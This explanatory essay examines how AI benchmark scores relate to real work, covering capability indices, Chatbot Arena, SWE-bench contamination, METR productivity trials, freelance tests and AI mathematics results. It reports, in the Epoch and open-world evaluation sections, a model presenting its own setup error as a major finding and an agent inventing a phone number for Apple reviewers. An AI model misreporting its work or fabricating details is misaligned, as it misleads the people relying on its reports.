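The last two rows match recent records. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on its release on 9 November 2026. The previous high was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top, although neither met Epoch's standard for an employee.

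OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Since then, the record has risen by 14 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that the rate for non-reasoning models is 6 points a year. By the formula, a 14-point gain would raise a model's score from 50 to 75 percent on WeirdML and from 50 to 95 percent on ARC-AGI.

The faster rise began at different times at different companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, looks at each developer separately and finds that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. A change in the overall trend can therefore reflect a change at whichever company is in the lead.

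### What the second factor captures

The index works only if one number describes a model reasonably well. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings on different benchmarks, and the figure was nearly as high for tests of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding. But some benchmarks have results from models released many years apart. Newer models will outrank older ones on almost any test, which raises the correlation, as it did in the example with two generations.

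Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains after removing the general component, which captured about half the variation in its data. The second component was only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are better than expected at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and worse than expected at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI.

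This component matches Anthropic's focus on coding agents. Epoch uses it to discuss two explanations for the general component. In Epoch's "deep" world, a single ability underlies success on apparently unrelated tasks, so improving that ability raises scores on all of them. In its "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers pay for all of that work.

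Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent explanation, and thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. An unusual benchmark that nobody had trained for would be a good test, and WeirdML comes fairly close. In a separate analysis, Epoch found that progress sped up on three of four measures after reasoning models appeared, but not on an index based on WeirdML's second version. That version gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. However, Epoch had only about a year of earlier data, so it could easily have missed a change.

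Even among the top models, an overall ranking can hide differences that matter to users. Bogaart and colleagues give a 99 percent probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. But Epoch's separate subject indices put Astra ahead in mathematics and Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering, by 167 to 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The 99 percent figure depends on the assumption that a single scale is the right way to compare them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field.

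### Knowing when not to answer

How often a model guesses has little to do with its overall rank. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which models may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, as a share of all the questions it didn't answer correctly.

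In late October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the firm's overall index with a guessing rate of 11 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50 percent. Gemini 4 Argon scored nine points below Carbon on the index but guessed less, at 4 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the index with a rate of 59 percent. The firm ran these models at different effort settings, which may explain some of the variation but probably not a range from 4 to 59 percent.

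Accuracy alone can hide how often a model gives false answers. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59 percent of the rest, while another answers 60 correctly and guesses wrongly on 4 percent of the rest. The first is more accurate but gives about 18 false answers, while the second gives fewer than two. Many benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to let the model guess.

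### Practice on the test task

Scores can also rise together because developers prepare their models for popular kinds of test, which Hardt treats as a separate problem from contamination. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared more than 50 open models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. Models trained after November 2023 did better than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power.

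When the researchers applied Hardt's remedy by giving every model the same additional training, the newer models' advantage disappeared. That advantage had apparently come from practice for such tests, not from getting more general ability out of the same computing power. The study covered only two benchmarks and left out the leading commercial models, so it doesn't show how much of today's progress comes from practice. But if developers train their models for all the major tests at once, a common factor will appear in the scores even if each kind of practice helps with only one test.

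### Choosing the tests

In the example with four models, C has the highest average. If the organisers replaced arithmetic with a second reading test, and every model scored the same on both reading tests, D would win by 71.7 to 68.3. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) call this problem *The Benchmark Lottery*. They reanalysed results on several popular collections of tests, including SuperGLUE, and found that choosing different tasks could substantially change the order of the models. A method may therefore become popular partly because it happened to suit the tasks in common use at the time.

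The seemingly obvious remedy of including as many different tests as possible can make rankings less stable. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats tests as voters and models as candidates. Suppose X beats Y on three of five tests, and the organisers rank models by their average place. X leads with an average of 1.4 to Y's 1.6. Then somebody adds a model Z, which loses to Y on all five tests but beats X on the two where Y beat X. X now has three first places and two third places, an average of 1.8. Y still averages 1.6 and takes the lead, although neither X nor Y has changed.

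The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings has some flaw of this kind unless it violates another basic requirement, such as not letting a single voter decide everything. Collections that average scores instead of ranks avoid this problem, but their results still depend on how much weight each test gets. Zhang and Hardt examined 18 benchmark setups of both types and found that the more the tests disagreed about the order of the models, the more easily trivial changes altered the final ranking. If all the tests agree, the ranking is stable, but any one of them would have produced the same ranking.

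### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena uses questions from its visitors instead of a fixed set of tests. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings similar to chess ratings. Companies soon began citing high leaderboard rankings when they launched models.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused the site of favouring a few large companies. These companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the result they liked. Meta, for example, tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30 percent. Several members of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on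 the leaderboard.

The best of many results may lead because of luck, as with Baidu's repeated submissions to the ImageNet server. If chance typically moves a rating by 10 points (one standard deviation), the best of 27 identical versions will look about 20 points better than it is. A 20-point advantage corresponds to winning roughly 53 percent of votes against an equal opponent, which can be enough to change the order near the top of the ranking.

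Data from the site can also help a company train for it. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test built from visitors' requests, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied that its policy on private testing was public and that any developer could test privately. It said that a released model's rating is based on new votes, so the effect of early luck fades, and that results on ArenaHard are not results on the Arena. It also disputed the figures on open models.

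Fresh votes address the objection about luck, as long as the company releases the version it tested, but they don't remove the advantage of trying 27 versions that really differ and picking the one visitors like best. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place on the leaderboard. The version Meta had released to the public later entered at about 32nd. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised.

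## Results outside the tests: code, paid work and research

The answer that Chatbot Arena's visitors prefer isn't always the one that would get more work done. Checking whether higher scores go with more useful work requires examining the work itself. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for software, where the best-known benchmark consists of repairs made to real programs.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench

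*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of the same name, with tasks taken from 12 open-source projects written in Python. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request that the project has since dealt with. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and must write a change to the code, called a patch. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second passes both before and after the fix, and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if its patch passes every test. The paper reported that the best model of the time solved about 2 percent of the tasks.

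Some SWE-bench tasks were unfair because their tests rejected correct fixes or their descriptions were too vague to act on. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and in August 2024 released 500 of the better ones as SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company tracked models' ability to complete such tasks under its Preparedness Framework, a scheme for monitoring dangerous capabilities. The score could therefore affect a safety judgement as well as the results table at a model's launch. Other developers also adopted the test and routinely reported their scores when announcing new models.

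In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The record had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test were limiting scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how engineers audited 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In one, the tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another, the original human patch fixed three issues and the tests check all three, but the model is told about only one.

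Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks were flawed. OpenAI found 82 flawed tasks, so at least 16 percent of the test is flawed, even if the 362 unaudited tasks are all sound. Epoch has since changed its verdict and now labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. If nobody could solve those 82 tasks without luck or inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6 percent, and the record was already close to that.

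OpenAI's other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points, or about as much as the record had gained in six months. In one case, the model's written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the issue didn't mention, along with the correct version of the software that had introduced it. An experienced user of that software might have known this too. Questioning three models from different companies produced more direct evidence. Given a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the fix word for word, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code.

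OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the test no longer reflect meaningful improvement in software development is stronger than its evidence supports. The evidence shows that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI also had a competitive reason to abandon the test, because Anthropic's models had led on it for most of its history. Still, the published examples are strong evidence of contamination. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, a successor on which it found milder contamination and no model that could recite a complete fix.

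### Would the maintainers accept it?

Strict tests make a score too low, but tests can also pass code that nobody would want. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by five models. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automatic tests. Maintainers decide what goes into a project's code, and these four did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

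The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a rate of 34 percent would become an adjusted score of 50. On this scale, the maintainers' approval rate was on average 24 points below the score from the automatic tests, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as hard on good AI patches as on good human ones. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points.

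Many rejections were for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions, which an agent could perhaps correct if told to. More seriously, some patches broke other code, and some did not fix the problem at all, although they had passed every test.

METR also found that approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result is fragile. It is not statistically significant at the usual level, it largely disappears when the analysis includes only record-setting models, and it reverses in one of the three projects.

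The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. The newest model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from September 2025. The study therefore shows how misleading it was at that time to read a score of 60 percent as "resolves 60 percent of real issues", but not how many patches from the agents of late 2026 the maintainers would accept. The repairs were also small, as the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average. An earlier, similar comparison by METR covered much larger changes, but it used 18 tasks, one model and METR's own staff as reviewers.

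### Does AI save developers time?

A patch that needs correcting may still save time, and a perfect one may cost time if somebody has to check it for an hour. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, measured this directly in a randomised trial for METR. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, most of them taking an hour or two, and something close to a coin toss decided for each task whether they could use AI. The effect is

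$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}} - 1$$

Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted time savings of nearly 40 percent. At that time, the leading models could complete 40 to 52 percent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own.

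Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI helped. In one, developers wrote a very basic web server 56 percent faster with it, but this is a self-contained exercise that models had probably seen many times in training. Field studies had found increases of 14 to 51 percent in measures such as the number of code changes. Those measures can rise without developers doing more work, for example if they split their work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the tasks before randomly deciding whether developers could use AI for each one. But their result is narrow, because it applies to experts using the tools of early 2025 on large, mature projects they knew extremely well.

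That result is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The table gives the estimates from METR (2026).

| Developers | Period | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 experienced developers | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
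| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, but the estimates are probably too pessimistic. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the other five. The true saving is 25 percent. If the developer holds back four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial measures a saving of only 8 percent.

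METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part. Some developers ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, so they couldn't say how long either had taken. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. Its progress report from the same month makes a stronger claim, and METR (2026) describes the new data as suggesting a material speedup. A speedup is plausible, but the claim rests largely on interviews and on reasoning about the missing tasks.

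In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents typically reported that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The speed figure may be higher because people use AI for extra tasks that are worth less to them. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered that developers in the first trial had misjudged even whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

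Companies can also measure output by counting code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies researchers more than doubled their effective output, under standard economic assumptions and if a line of code is still worth what it used to be. Others at METR disagree. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, 2026) reports that by the third quarter each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. That doesn't mean they did 45 times as much research, and the count becomes a less useful measure of output as it grows faster.

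### Freelance projects and office tasks

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) is the closest thing to a market test for work outside software. It uses 240 freelance projects from 23 fields that clients had paid people to do. An agent receives the brief and files, and human judges decide whether its result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent of 2025 met this standard on 2.5 percent of the projects, or about six. Nearly half of the failures involved poor-quality work, and more than a third involved missing or malformed files.

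*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 of 240 projects. It lists Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21 percent. With that many projects, chance moves a score of 41 percent by about six points either way, so both the rise over 13 months and the lead over those two models are too large to be luck.

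This is strong evidence that agents can now do a good deal of work that people pay for. But the index is itself a benchmark, though closer to real use than most, so developers can train their models on similar projects. It also doesn't test whether an agent can find clients, ask what they want and revise the work when they change their minds, as a freelancer must. Completing a project in the index doesn't show that anybody would hire the agent, and some failed projects may have needed only a few corrections to be acceptable.

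In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) examined this last point using their own jobs at Epoch AI. They gave models regular tasks, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and marked the results against the criteria they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back. When Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a major finding about the models it was testing.

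Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and the four other models that Hong tested in November also fell short of that standard. The standard is demanding, and the set of tasks is biased against the models in one respect. Epoch had removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If an organisation drops each task once a model can do it, the models will always appear to fail at everything.

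Epoch is also one small research organisation, and existing tests cover few other kinds of workplace. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that most tests of agents cover a single field, such as coding or law. OpenAI's GDPval, one of the broadest, covers 44 occupations with 30 tasks each. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists more than 900, many of which involve physical work that no language model can attempt.

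Kan and colleagues think such breadth is a mistake. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. They argue that the most expensive models will matter most in a few fields, because many other tasks don't justify the price. That approach makes sense for following the leading models, but a rising GDPx score can't support a claim about work in general, because the test's makers chose fields where they expected AI to matter.

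### Watching one agent do one large job

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, propose replacing large sets of tasks with open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one long job, usually in the real world, and researchers read the record of what it did. They may step in if the agent gets stuck on something irrelevant, such as a website's check that the visitor is human. An ordinary benchmark would count that as a failure, so scores can understate ability as well as overstate it. Benchmarks can also understate ability because long jobs are too expensive to include in large numbers. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on having agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and nobody could afford to repeat that for hundreds of tasks.

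For their first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and see the app through review. It succeeded, with one avoidable intervention after it forgot where it had stored some login details. The job cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on writing the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review. The record also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which a pass mark would not have shown.

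A single success shows that an agent can do the job, but it is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed. An agent that succeeds in one attempt out of 20 still has a 5 percent chance of succeeding the first time. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their open-world evaluations can't rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do. Human help also makes it hard to tell how much of the result is the agent's work. Kapoor and colleagues see these evaluations mainly as a way to get early warning, alongside benchmarks, of developments such as agents submitting large numbers of apps to app stores, which may happen soon.

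### Mathematics without an answer key

Open problems in mathematics have no answer key that could be wrong, and a model can't have memorised a solution unless someone had published it unnoticed. Experts can still check a proposed proof, as can a program such as Lean, which verifies every step.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. They include the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal models. Frequent mention is a measure of interest rather than difficulty, but famous problems are the ones on which the most people have already tried and failed.

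The largest batch of results came on 6 October, when OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and 63 percent of the results were full solutions. The success rate was therefore 9 percent, or 6 percent counting only full solutions. Even the 6 percent is far more impressive than a perfect score on questions with known answers, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows what the questions were.

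The release included complete Lean proofs for 42 percent of the results. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three others and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching through many cases. Most of the rest were general arguments.

Mathematicians' reactions give some idea of the solutions' quality. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had considered one of the results "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The model had evidently learned the technique from human papers, but it applied it to these problems without guidance from any paper.

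These results are better evidence of what models can do with their developer's help than of what a model can do alone. OpenAI chose the problems and published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't fully separate the model's contribution from that of the people directing it. The amount of computing also matters, though it was modest in this case. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that it cost $100 to $1,000 per result.

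Earlier benchmark results had pointed in the right direction. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and scores on harder tests kept rising. Interpreting those gains as growing mathematical ability was more accurate than attributing them all to contamination.

GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems with known answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model had already helped to solve long-open problems by then, so the benchmark confirmed the ability more than it predicted it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that as late as August, AI's greatest successes in mathematics were on problems posed by one man, Paul Erdős. Within two months they extended to most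 areas of the subject, a change that a saturated test can't measure.

One successful case also can't show that the method works in general. Scores on almost every AI benchmark rose in 2025 and 2026, so a rising score would have seemed like a sign of the breakthrough in whichever field it happened.

### Why ability can rise before output

So far there is much less evidence of AI's contribution in the economy than in mathematics journals. The economist Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent if the accompanying stock market boom is included. These gains come from spending on AI, not from work done by it. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

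Part of the reason may be that almost finished work is often of little use. Suppose a task has ten requirements, the result is usable only if all ten are met, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A rise from 65 to 80 percent adds as many points to a benchmark score as a rise from 80 to 95, but the second yields five times as many additional finished tasks. This calculation assumes that a task's requirements are independent, which real ones aren't, and a person can often repair a partial result at a profit. Still, Hong and colleagues suspect that a similar effect explains why economic effects have lagged behind scores, and they expect a much larger impact as AI becomes able to finish more tasks.

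Most jobs also include work that AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes a share $s$ of a job $k$ times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

A person who spends 40 percent of the week writing code and starts doing it ten times as fast will finish the week's work only 1.6 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, they would finish only 1.7 times as fast. The rest of the week goes on meetings, decisions and checking, and checking may take longer because there is more to check.

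Some users also have no use for extra ability. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that most everyday users will find Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5, and that the difference shows on long or difficult tasks. That fits the Remote Labor Index, where Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many projects as Opus 5.5. To benefit, a company has to find such tasks, then reorganise its work so that an agent can do them. Any gains take even longer to appear in productivity statistics. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the day of Furman's estimate, so the model could not have affected the productivity data.

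Research may take the longest to affect measured output, because a theorem has no price and adds almost nothing at first. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. One is a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which is used throughout signal processing, but the improvement is far too small to matter in practice. Aaronson still has no doubt that some of the ideas will be useful once people understand them.

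All of these explanations predict strong scores and weak productivity for a while, but the same pattern would appear if scores exaggerated what models can do. It is hard to distinguish these possibilities using national statistics. If AI doubled the productivity of 5 percent of the economy's work, total productivity would rise by about 2.6 percent, by the same formula. Over five years, that would add about half a percentage point to annual growth, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. Evidence from particular workplaces is more useful for now. If delay is the main reason, organisations that hand over whole tasks, as Epoch has begun to do with its charts, should see large gains on those tasks well before they appear in national figures.
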